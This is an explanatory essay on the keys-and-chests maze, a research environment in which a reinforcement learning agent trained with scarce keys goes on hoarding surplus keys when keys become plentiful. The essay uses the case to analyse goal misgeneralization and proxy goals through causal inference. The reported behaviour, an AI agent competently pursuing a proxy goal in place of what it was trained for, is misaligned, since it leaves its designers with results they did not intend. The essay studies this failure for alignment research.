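# Keys and chests: how scarcity in training turns a means to reward into a proxy goal

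## The task and the ideas needed to follow it

Keys and chests is a small maze game that researchers use to study what a program pursues after training. The program is trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The score goes up when the program opens a chest, and opening a chest takes a key. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues built the game and trained a program on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they moved the program to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

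Training never rewarded the program for getting a key. Keys did lead to reward, though, because no chest opens without one. This makes the game different from better-known examples, in which the thing the program pursues was only near the reward during training.

### The rules

The agent, the program that chooses the moves, walks around a grid with walls. On each step it moves up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. It automatically picks up any key it moves onto, and it can carry any number of keys. Any key opens any chest. If the agent moves onto a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens, which uses up the chest and one key. If it has no key, nothing happens, and the chest does not block its way. The agent receives a reward each time it opens a chest, but none for picking up or holding keys.

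The agent decides only where to walk, not whether to pick something up or open something. An agent that walked only towards keys would still open every chest it happened to cross while holding a key, which makes it harder to tell from the score alone what the agent is trying to reach.

Versions of the game differ in size and in how they end. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* on a 13 × 13 grid with at most ten keys and ten chests. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k,c)$ chests. In their version, an attempt ends when the agent has opened that many or after 128 steps. They mostly use mazes with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent can open at most three chests in both.

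### Policy, reward, return and value

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a mapping from states to actions, where a state is everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next. In the maze, the state consists of the walls, the agent's position, the remaining keys and chests, and the keys the agent already carries. Two possible policies are "go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest, and repeat" and "go to the nearest key until no keys are left, then look for chests". In practice, the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Nobody writes either rule into the network. Instead, training adjusts the numbers so that behavior that brings more reward becomes more frequent.

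The reward is the number that the environment returns after each step. Here it is 1 on a step that opens a chest and 0 on every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, with later rewards shrunk a little. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, sets how much: it is a number just below 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more. If the agent opens its chests on steps $s_1, \dots, s_m$, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compute the return as

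$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,s_i - 1}.$$

Both they and Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999, which gives the agent only a weak reason to hurry. If the agent opens three chests, on steps 20, 45 and 80, its return is about 2.86. If it first wanders for 30 steps and then does exactly the same, its return drops to about 2.78.

The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there onwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that reward measures immediate performance, while value measures performance in the long run. An effective agent therefore chooses by value. Suppose an agent with an empty inventory steps onto a key while several chests stand nearby. The reward for that step is 0, but the value of its state rises because it can now earn reward that was previously out of reach. If the agent already carries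 three keys and only three chests remain, a fourth key does not change the best attainable return. The agent does not know the true values, so it estimates them from the mazes it has met.

### Levels and where they come from

A level is one maze together with its objects. An agent trained on a single level could memorize a sequence of moves, and Langosco and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to do this when the training environment lacks variety. Researchers therefore use a level generator, a program that creates levels at random. The generator of Abdel Sadek and colleagues puts a wall on each square of the grid with probability 25%, then places the agent, the keys and the chests on different free squares. It does not check that the agent can reach the keys and chests, so a level with 3 keys may have only 2 that the agent can reach.

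The training distribution is the probability of each level appearing in training, and the generator's settings determine it. Changing "3 keys, 10 chests" to "10 keys, 3 chests" gives a new distribution over the same family of mazes. The same procedure generates the walls, the moves work as before, and each chest still gives a reward of 1. An agent that trains on the first distribution and then plays on the second is working out of distribution, in conditions that were rare or absent in its training.

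### Hubinger's call and Barnett's proposal

The game came out of a discussion about inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its trainers optimized it for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) had given that discussion much of its vocabulary, including the word "mesa-optimization" for when a learned model is itself an optimizer. The worry is that such a model might optimize for something other than the training objective.

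This was mostly theory, and Evan Hubinger wanted experiments. His list of proposals, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, included one under the heading "Objective unidentifiability". It proposed training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives favour different behaviour, to see which one it follows. On 23 September 2019 he published a fuller plan for the experiment he most wanted somebody to run. In his example, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end, and then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It might fail to navigate at all, go to the end as intended, or navigate skilfully to the arrow. Hubinger wanted to see the last of these. He also saw that the demonstration could be trivial, because nobody should be very surprised when an agent learns the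 wrong one of two objectives that coincide exactly in training. He therefore asked for an environment natural enough that the coincidence did not look contrived.

Barnett answered within days. He kept the maze and replaced the arrow with keys and chests, and his central idea was to control the ratio between them. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. An agent that heads for keys then needs hardly any effort to find chests, because it will nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. Barnett also suggested keeping the training episodes (single attempts at a level) so short that the agent almost never runs out of keys. As long as another key is waiting, going to it still works, and the agent seldom reaches the stage at which only searching for chests would earn reward. He hoped that under these conditions the agent would learn the simple objective of collecting as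 many keys as possible.

Collecting keys is a proxy goal, a goal that leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended one in training but to different behavior elsewhere. The intended goal is what training rewards, which here is opening chests. The two goals differ slightly even in training, because an agent can hold a key it has not yet used. This difference partly answers Hubinger's worry about triviality.

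For the test, Barnett reversed the ratio of keys to chests and made the maze much larger than any the agent had trained on. If the agent moves around this maze easily and gathers many keys but opens few or no chests, it is clearly competent and clearly not using that competence to open chests. To strengthen the evidence, he proposed comparing the trained agent with two hard-coded agents, whose behavior a person has written by hand. One would follow the best possible policy for collecting keys, and the other would do the same for opening chests. If the trained agent behaves more like the first, it has probably learned the proxy.

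Chests open on contact, so even a pure key collector sometimes earns reward. The comparison is useful because the first hard-coded agent shows how many chests such a collector opens by accident. Its weakness is that a trained agent need not resemble either extreme. Langosco and colleagues describe theirs as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", which is closer to a mixture.

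The agent trained by Abdel Sadek and colleagues sees the complete grid and its own inventory, yet under standard training it over-collects keys. The failure evidently does not require a restricted view. One early reader of the proposal had doubted that it would work if the agent could see the whole maze, because such an agent can easily discover the policy of going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would still do well once keys became plentiful. The reader expected the failure mainly in agents that see only a small patch around themselves, say 5 × 5 squares, and have to explore. The reader was right, however, that a policy that works in both kinds of maze exists and that the training levels do not prevent the agent from finding it.

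Barnett added an analogy with human evolution. Calories were scarce in the environment where humans evolved, and craving them helped humans reproduce. In much of the modern world calories are no longer scarce, but people still crave them, sometimes enough to harm their ability to reproduce. Keys correspond to calories, and opened chests to offspring. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar comparison, in which people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. A commenter on Barnett's proposal noted that sunlight and company were abundant in the ancestral environment, so many people who now lack them suffer for it but make little effort to get them. Chests were similarly abundant in training, so an agent that never had to search for one may have learned little about searching.

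The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because overeating is harmful in itself, while collecting an extra key only uses up the steps the agent takes to fetch it.

### Goal misgeneralization

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, a term Langosco and colleagues took from Rohin Shah. By their definition, it occurs when a trained agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize a different reward, as if it pursued a proxy goal.

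The second part excludes plain loss of capability. An agent that walks into walls in the reversed maze, or circles in a corner, also earns little, but no goal makes sense of what it does. To draw this line formally, Langosco and colleagues take the agent's path $\tau$ and compare two explanations of it. The first averages over goal-seeking agents with different possible reward functions $R$, the second over "devices" $d$, which are policies that no goal has shaped:

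$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone has seen the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its paths, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

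Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, and paths that mostly wandered at random got about 0.07, so the method separates the two failures there. They acknowledge that it becomes impossible to compute in larger environments, so keys and chests has to be judged by watching what the agent does and finding a plausible goal that fits.

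In the definition, "as if" describes the agent's behavior, not what happens inside the network. Barnett had presented his game as a way to create a mesa-optimizer, but readers immediately pointed out that an agent could collect keys through simple habits, without searching internally for the best plan. Langosco and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and they do not claim to have shown mesa-optimization.

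Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the designer writes the wrong reward. Suppose the designer had given the agent a reward of 1 for each key as well, thinking this would speed up learning. An agent that hoarded keys would then score well, and the fault would be the designer's. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the agent's score on the reward function it was trained on. An agent with a misspecified reward does something unintended but scores highly, while one whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly.

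*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) has an example with the same clean division. An agent must visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode, while a partner bot visits them on its own route. The agent gets positive reward for visiting the right sphere and negative reward for visiting a wrong one. Following the partner earns positive reward if the partner takes the spheres in the correct order. If the partner takes them in a wrong order, the reward turns negative at once, so a flaw in the reward can't explain why an agent keeps following.

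In keys and chests, the reward is likewise correct throughout. The agent receives 1 for a chest and 0 for a key, whether keys are scarce or plentiful. The agent no longer learns during the test, so the reward is then used only as an accurate score.

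## What the trained agent did, and what that shows

### The experiment

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first described the experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It was one of four in the paper, and as far as they knew, nobody had demonstrated this kind of failure in trained agents before. Most of the same people then revised the paper for the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, and that revision is the paper by Langosco and colleagues introduced above. The account of the keys-and-chests agent hardly changed between the two versions.

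The game is an adaptation of Heist, from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games with randomly generated levels. The software's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, describes the original Heist as a maze in which the player has to reach a gem behind colored locks, each needing a key of the same color. The adapted game drops the gem and the color matching. It keeps Heist's display of the keys the player is holding, which turned out to matter and appears as icons in the top right corner of the screen.

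Koch and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that improves the policy in small steps. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which estimates the value of the current state. In this agent, both take their input from the same image-processing network, which receives the game as pixels. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

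The network is feedforward, so it has no memory. Whatever rule the agent follows, it must choose each move using only the current picture of the game. It can't remember which corridors it has already searched, or that its last ten moves made no progress.

On the test levels, the agent left the last chest closed until it had collected all the keys. Occasionally it headed for the icons of the keys it was already holding and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, with one or more chests still closed.

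jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post of 23 June 2021, presented the same results with links to videos of the agent. (The username jbkjr is Koch's.) Neither the post nor the paper's section on the task gives the number of keys the agent picked up per level or the share of episodes that ended at the icons, so "all the keys" and "occasionally" are as precise as the description gets.

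### A return without a ceiling

In the revised paper, Langosco and colleagues plot the agent's average return on both kinds of level over the course of training. The return on the many-keys levels is much lower, but this is hard to interpret as a measure of the failure without knowing the best return those levels allow. The paper gives the ratio of keys to chests but not the number of objects, the time limit or the rule that ends an episode.

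Suppose a training level has $k$ keys and $2k$ chests, and a test level has $2m$ keys and $m$ chests. An agent can then open at most $\min(k, 2k) = k$ chests in training and $\min(2m, m) = m$ in the test. The two ratios say nothing about how $m$ compares with $k$. That depends on what the designer kept constant when reversing the ratio, as some invented numbers illustrate:

| Kept constant | Training level | Test level | Most chests, training | Most chests, test |
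|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of objects | 3 keys, 6 chests | 6 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 3 |
| Number of keys | 6 keys, 12 chests | 6 keys, 3 chests | 6 | 3 |
| Number of chests | 3 keys, 6 chests | 12 keys, 6 chests | 3 | 6 |

If training and test levels had the same number of keys, even a perfect agent would open only half as many chests in the test, so the lower curve would not be evidence about goals. An agent could also score the same on both kinds of level while missing half of the reward available in the test, if the number of chests were the one held constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid these problems by swapping the numbers of keys and chests, 3 and 10, between training and test, so an agent can open at most three chests in either.

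The graph also fits poorly with the behavior that the paper describes. An agent that collects every key before opening the last chest still opens all the chests. With a discount factor of 0.999, delaying the last chest by 100 steps reduces that one reward by less than 10%. For the return to be much lower, either the maximum possible return must be lower or some chests must still be closed when the episode ends. An agent stuck at the icons leaves chests closed, but that happened only occasionally. A tight time limit would also leave chests closed if the agent spent its steps on surplus keys, which are the keys left over once it has opened every chest it can reach. We can't tell which of these explains the graph without the missing numbers.

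Regret would be easier to interpret than return. It is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return, so readers wouldn't mistake a lower maximum return for a failure of the agent. If the paper reported both regret and the number of chests left closed, readers could distinguish an agent that is slow from one that never opens the chests.

Regret compares a result with the best case, so it can't distinguish a result that is merely suboptimal from one that does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this point about theoretical work in general in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and they propose a second reference value, the value that results if nobody deploys the agent. In the maze this baseline is zero, because chests don't open on their own. Nothing takes reward away either, so the key collector can waste an opportunity but can't do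 worse than no agent.

Barnett had also wanted to compare the trained agent's score with that of a hard-coded agent that pursues only keys. Neither the section on the task nor the forum post reports this comparison, so readers can't tell what "while sometimes visiting chests" shows about the agent's goals. If the trained agent opened about as many chests as the hard-coded agent would open by accident, chests would seem not to attract it at all. If it opened many more, it would be pursuing chests too, but less than it should.

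### Other descriptions that fit

An agent that collects every key in a maze it has never seen can find its way around, so a general breakdown of skill does not explain the result. It is less clear that "collect as many keys as possible" is the right description of its goal. Koch and colleagues define "objective" using what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means explaining a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A system has a goal, in this sense, if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behavior. They exclude trivial goals such as "do exactly what this policy does". The claim about keys should therefore be judged by how well it predicts the agent's behavior, and at least three other descriptions give similar predictions for the levels with many keys.

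One possibility is that the agent learned to do things in a fixed order. A commenter on the forum post suggested reading the behavior as "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent does go on to open all the chests when it doesn't get stuck at its inventory. Nobody answered in the comments. A memoryless network could easily implement such a habit, because the picture shows at every step whether a loose key is left. The habit does little harm in training because the keys soon run out. An agent like this does pursue chests, but in a wasteful order.

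The agent opens some chests while keys are still lying around. This is weak evidence against a strict version of the habit, because the agent may have opened those chests just by walking over them.

Another possibility is that the agent goes towards anything that looks like a key. The best evidence for this is the inventory icons in the corner, which look like keys but can't be picked up. In training, chests are everywhere, so the agent rarely holds a key for long and the corner is usually almost empty. On a many-keys level, the agent may end up with no loose keys in the maze, a row of icons in the corner and one chest far away. The icons are then the only things on the screen that look like keys, a situation the agent can hardly have seen in training.

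The agent doesn't give up when it gets no keys, but this doesn't show that it wasn't really pursuing them. It has no memory and no longer learns, so as long as the picture stays the same, it chooses its moves with the same probabilities, however often they have failed.

The third description is that the agent pursues chests but searches for them badly because it had little practice in training. On a level with few chests, it might open any chest close by and drift towards keys when no chest is near, because it doesn't know where else to go. This would be partly a loss of capability, so the label "goal misgeneralization" would fit less well.

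One reader of Barnett's proposal expected the failure mainly in agents with a restricted view. The reader argued that if such an agent remembers where it has been, and in training always sees a chest between one key and the next, then the policy "take any key in sight, and open any chest in sight if you have a key" does very well. In the test there is nearly always another key in sight, so the agent keeps collecting keys and spends no time looking for chests, although it would probably still open one it happened to see. If this is the mechanism, the hoarding should increase as the view shrinks. An agent that pursues keys for their own sake should hoard even with a full view.

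### How a perceptual explanation fared in another maze

A view can also be restricted unintentionally, as happened in a different experiment from the same paper. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem, which looks like a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from.

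They found a flaw in the original code. The game draws each level at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent. With 25 × 25 squares in the picture, each square is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely in about half, and the gem in only about 20%. So in many tests the agent couldn't see the red line and therefore hadn't rejected it.

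The same might happen to a chest in the adapted Heist, depending on the size of the maze and how the game draws the objects. If the last chest does vanish, the agent has only a partial view of the maze and lacks the memory that would help it search.

To remove the flaw, Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the game to a 5 × 5 maze without dead ends and drew the objects in pure colors. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values and the training levels, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

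In a maze experiment, researchers measured competence and preference separately. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. To check how often agents reach an object first by accident, they put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. Agents stepped on the invisible object on their way to the line about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a rate of 80% as a full preference. Nobody has published a similar check for keys and chests, where accidents matter at least as much.

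Most of the 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the choice depends on which part of the picture an agent relies on. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either, and the training task doesn't favor one over the other. An agent that relies on the red grid finds nothing bright where the green line is, so it goes to the gem. The agents that chose the green line would be those that rely on the green grid.

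To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines partly predicted its choice between a yellow gem and a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.56$). The researchers had expected a closer relationship.

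One result contradicted the explanation. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background had only the red grid to go by, so they should all have made the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem. Instead, they split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know why. So the color grids explain a good part of the original preference, but not all of it.

The apparent preference between color and shape was largely an accident of how each network detected its target, and describing the keys-and-chests agent as pursuing keys could hide a similar accident. The random seed alone also changed what the agents pursued. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. Koch and colleagues describe the behavior of "an agent" on the many-keys levels and do not say how many training runs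 produced agents that hoarded keys.

Replications help with this second worry. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the paper's CoinRun experiment, which uses a platform game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Their agent also ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. The closest thing to a replication of keys and chests is the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose agents also collect more keys than they need. The original agent's hoarding is therefore unlikely to be the result of a single unlucky seed. But their version is a separate program with its own mazes, so it can't show how the original agent came to hoard.

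### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Nearly all the explanations predict that the agent will walk towards a key in the many-keys levels, so specially built levels would be better for comparing the explanations. In the situations below, the agent already holds one key, and each explanation predicts a different combination of results across the situations.

| Situation | Pursues keys | Keys first, then chests | Drawn to whatever looks like a key | Searches badly for chests |
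|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loose key and the only closed chest are equally near, in opposite directions | Goes to the key | Goes to the key | Goes to the key | Goes to the chest |
| No loose keys; the only closed chest is far away | Heads nowhere in particular | Takes a short route to the chest | Heads for the icon | Wanders, may find the chest late |
| No loose keys; the icon is in a different corner | No change | No change | Heads for the new corner | No change |

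In the second situation, it matters that the chest is far away. The training levels often leave an agent holding a key near a chest, so even an agent that mostly pursues keys has probably learned to open a nearby chest.

Moving the icon is a better test than removing it. The network has no memory, so the icon is its only sign that the agent is holding a key. If the icon were removed, even an agent that pursues chests might sensibly ignore them.

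Even a clear result with the icon would mainly show what the network treats as a key. An agent that pursues keys might recognize them by their color, and then anything of that color would attract it too, so pursuing keys overlaps with being drawn to whatever looks like a key. The habit of order and the weak search are more serious rival explanations, because under both the agent is still pursuing chests.

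The counts would be meaningful only if researchers also ran training many times and checked for accidents like the invisible object in the Maze study. A real agent may well show mixed behavior, such as going to the loose key 70% of the time and then taking a fairly direct route to the chest.

Measurements inside the network could add to this. Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. One could run a similar test for keys and chests by adding a surplus key to an image and checking whether the critic's estimate rises. A surplus key doesn't change the true value of the state, so a consistent rise would mean that the critic overvalues keys.

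A rise in the critic's value estimates would still not prove that the actor is pursuing keys. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to states in which the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, even though they were trained together. The critic's estimates and the actor's moves would need separate tests in a key-collecting agent too.

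Another method is to look for plans in a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a grid. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a particular fact from that activity. One kind of probe predicted which squares the agent would later move onto, and another predicted which direction it would push the boxes. The smaller probes had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to memorize the answers. To check that the information came from the network and not from the probes' own calculations, the researchers trained other probes on the raw picture of the game for comparison. They could decode whole routes from the network's last layer before the agent had walked them.

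A probe of this kind on the Heist agent could show whether the network already encodes the route to the last chest while the agent is still walking to surplus keys. If it does, "keys first, then chests" becomes much more plausible. A negative result would be less informative, because the Heist agent's network may have no plan for a probe to find, whatever the agent is pursuing. It processes each picture in a single pass, while the Sokoban network does three rounds of computation at each step and has internal cells that hold their state.

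## Two ways a proxy can come to track reward

However the agent's goal is best described, keys and reward went together in its training levels, as did the right-hand end of the level and reward in CoinRun. The two failures look alike from the outside, because in both games the agent keeps pursuing something that no longer comes with reward. But keys came with reward because they helped to produce it, while the end of the level came with reward only because the coin was always there.

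Langosco and colleagues hint at this difference. In their other games the proxy was perfectly correlated with the intended goal during training, and they call keys and chests "a different type of example". They also list it under "instrumental goals", separately from the direction and location proxies. They do not draw a causal graph for either game, so the two graphs below, the effect sizes and the comparison between the games are inferences from the published rules. The concepts come from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations.

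### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give each variable a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the graph. Leaving out an arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ therefore means claiming that changing $Z$ makes no difference to $Y$ as long as $Y$'s inputs stay the same.

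Two variables can be correlated for different reasons. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers informativeness as a possible reason, since a more informative answer may be both longer and better. Informativeness is then a common cause of length and quality, and neither affects the other. In other cases, one variable affects the other through a third, called a mediator. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is the mediator.

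An intervention can distinguish these cases by setting a variable from outside, regardless of the value its usual causes would have given it. In the model, this means replacing that variable's function with a constant and leaving the other functions alone. Pearl and Bareinboim write this as $do(X = x)$. $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ after somebody sets $X$ to $x$, whereas $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is its distribution among the cases where $X$ happened to be $x$. For example, padding an answer with filler intervenes on its length without making it more informative, so its quality does not improve, even though long answers are better on average.

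### The coin and the end wall

The CoinRun agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. In training, the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall:

$$\text{end wall} \leftarrow \text{layout} \rightarrow \text{coin's position} \rightarrow \text{coin touched} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

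Whether the agent touches the coin also depends on its route. The layout determines both where the wall is and where the coin is, but the wall does not cause the reward.

Moving the coin to the middle of the level replaces the mechanism that used to set its position and leaves the wall where it was. This breaks the correlation between the wall's position and the reward's. Langosco and colleagues did this by placing the coin at random, and the agent generally went past it to the end of the level. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than they estimated an agent that could not see it would. Moving the wall instead of the coin would leave the reward unchanged, as long as the agent could still reach the coin.

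### The key and the chest

In keys and chests, the proxy lies on the reward path itself:

$$\text{keys collected} \rightarrow \text{chests opened} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

Keys lead to reward through the number of chests the agent opens. That number also depends on how many chests the agent can reach and how much time it has.

Moving the keys to other squares changes the agent's route, but each key still opens a chest. With an extra key while chests were plentiful, the agent could open one more chest and earn one more reward. So intervening on the keys doesn't break the link between keys and reward. Intervening further along the path does. If the locks jammed or the chests ran out, extra keys would earn no more reward.

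An agent that reaches the end of a CoinRun training level also gets the coin, because the two are in the same place. A key comes before the reward, so an agent can have a key without getting the reward. For example, it could gather three keys and leave all ten chests unopened. This is why Barnett's design needed chests to be plentiful.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition of a proxy goal does not separate the two cases. Under their definition, it doesn't matter why the proxy and intended goals lead to similar behavior in training, so "go to the end of the level" and "collect keys" can both qualify. That generality suits their purpose, which is to compare training methods without knowing the proxy in advance, but it leaves out what a key does for the agent.

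### What one more key does

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) distinguishes a variable's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect is how the outcome changes when we set the variable and let everything downstream respond. The controlled direct effect is how the outcome changes when we also fix the mediators at chosen values.

Let $K$ be the number of keys the agent collects, $O$ the number of chests it opens and $R$ its total reward, without discounting. Suppose it can reach $c$ chests and has time to use its keys, so that $O = \min(K,c)$ and $R = O$. Going from $k$ keys to $k+1$ then has the total effect

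$$E[R \mid do(K=k+1)] - E[R \mid do(K=k)] = \min(k+1,c) - \min(k,c).$$

This is 1 as long as $k$ is smaller than $c$, and 0 for every surplus key. In training it is a little below 1 on average, because the agent sometimes runs out of time. For the controlled direct effect, fix the number of opened chests at some value $o$:

$$E[R \mid do(K=k+1,\,O=o)] - E[R \mid do(K=k,\,O=o)] = o - o = 0.$$

The direct effect is zero in both training and the test, because the game gives no reward for keys themselves. If rewards are discounted, one also has to hold constant the steps on which the chests open. Otherwise a detour to a key could lower the return by delaying the same chests, which would look like a small negative direct effect.

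The end wall in CoinRun also has a direct effect of zero, so this number alone can't distinguish it from a key. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, points out that controlled direct effects do not capture indirect effects, which a cause has only because it influences the mediator. An experimenter can't isolate the indirect effect by holding a variable constant either, because that would not block the direct arrow from cause to outcome. Pearl's solution is to withhold the cause and give the mediator the value it would have had with the cause present. In his example, a drug gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug.

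In the maze, one would withhold the extra key but open by hand the chest it would have opened. If there is a spare chest, the reward rises by exactly 1, so a key affects reward only through the chest it opens. The end wall has no such indirect effect, because moving it would not change whether the agent touches the coin.

Pearl also explains why people often care about direct effects. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves promote thrombosis. The pill's total effect therefore differs between populations, because it depends on how likely the women would be to become pregnant without it. The direct effect is a biological relationship that holds across populations, and Pearl considers it more useful for explanation and policy. Keys also have a total effect that varies between levels and a direct effect that does not. But a key's direct effect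 on reward is zero, so an agent that valued keys by it would never fetch one and never open a chest. The agent needs to value keys by their total effect and to know when that effect changes.

### An effect that does not carry over

During training, the agent chooses its moves partly at random, so from the same picture it sometimes steps onto a key and sometimes walks past it. Since only chance decides between the moves given the picture, no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the reward that follows. Comparing what follows each choice therefore amounts to a randomized experiment. Its result, that fetching a key causes one more chest to be opened, is correct for the training levels.

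Pearl and Bareinboim study when such a finding holds somewhere else. They call an effect transportable if one can compute it for a new population from experiments in the old population and observations in both. In their first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from the trial and weight it by New York's ages:

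$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $z$ is age, and the asterisk marks New York. Pearl and Bareinboim record such assumptions in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that point to each mechanism in which the two populations may differ. In this example, an extra node points to age, and none points to the outcome.

For the maze, an extra node would point to the numbers of keys and chests, but not to the rule for opening a chest or to the reward. Let $z$ now be whether a spare chest is left, meaning a closed, reachable chest that will still be closed after the agent uses the keys in its inventory. In both kinds of level, one more key lets the agent open one more chest if a spare is left and none otherwise. The average effect of a key is therefore the share of pickups at which a spare chest is left. That share is 100% with 3 keys and 10 reachable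 chests, but 30% with 10 keys and 3 chests if the agent collects every key.

The formula needs both effects, but training supplies only one of them. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the researchers have an estimate for every age group. If nobody over 60 lived in Los Angeles, the trial would give them no estimate to apply to New Yorkers over 60. The agent is in that position because it hardly ever picks up a key in training when no spare chest is left. It could work out the missing effect if it had learned that every chest uses up a key and applied that rule to the new levels. If it keeps acting on the average effect from training, it acts as if that effect were directly transportable, Pearl and Bareinboim's term for an effect that is the same in both places without any adjustment.

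*Goal Misgeneralization* varied the length of training episodes in a game called Monster Gridworld, which affected whether agents experienced levels without monsters. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. This agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. An agent trained on 100 steps, which had experienced levels without monsters, behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200.

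So a gap in experience can produce the failure, at least in that game, and closing the gap removed it, though longer episodes may have changed other things about the training. Shields also differ from keys because they prevent a loss rather than bring a gain. But a key collector, like the shield collector, partly creates its own new situation by using up the chests that made the keys valuable.

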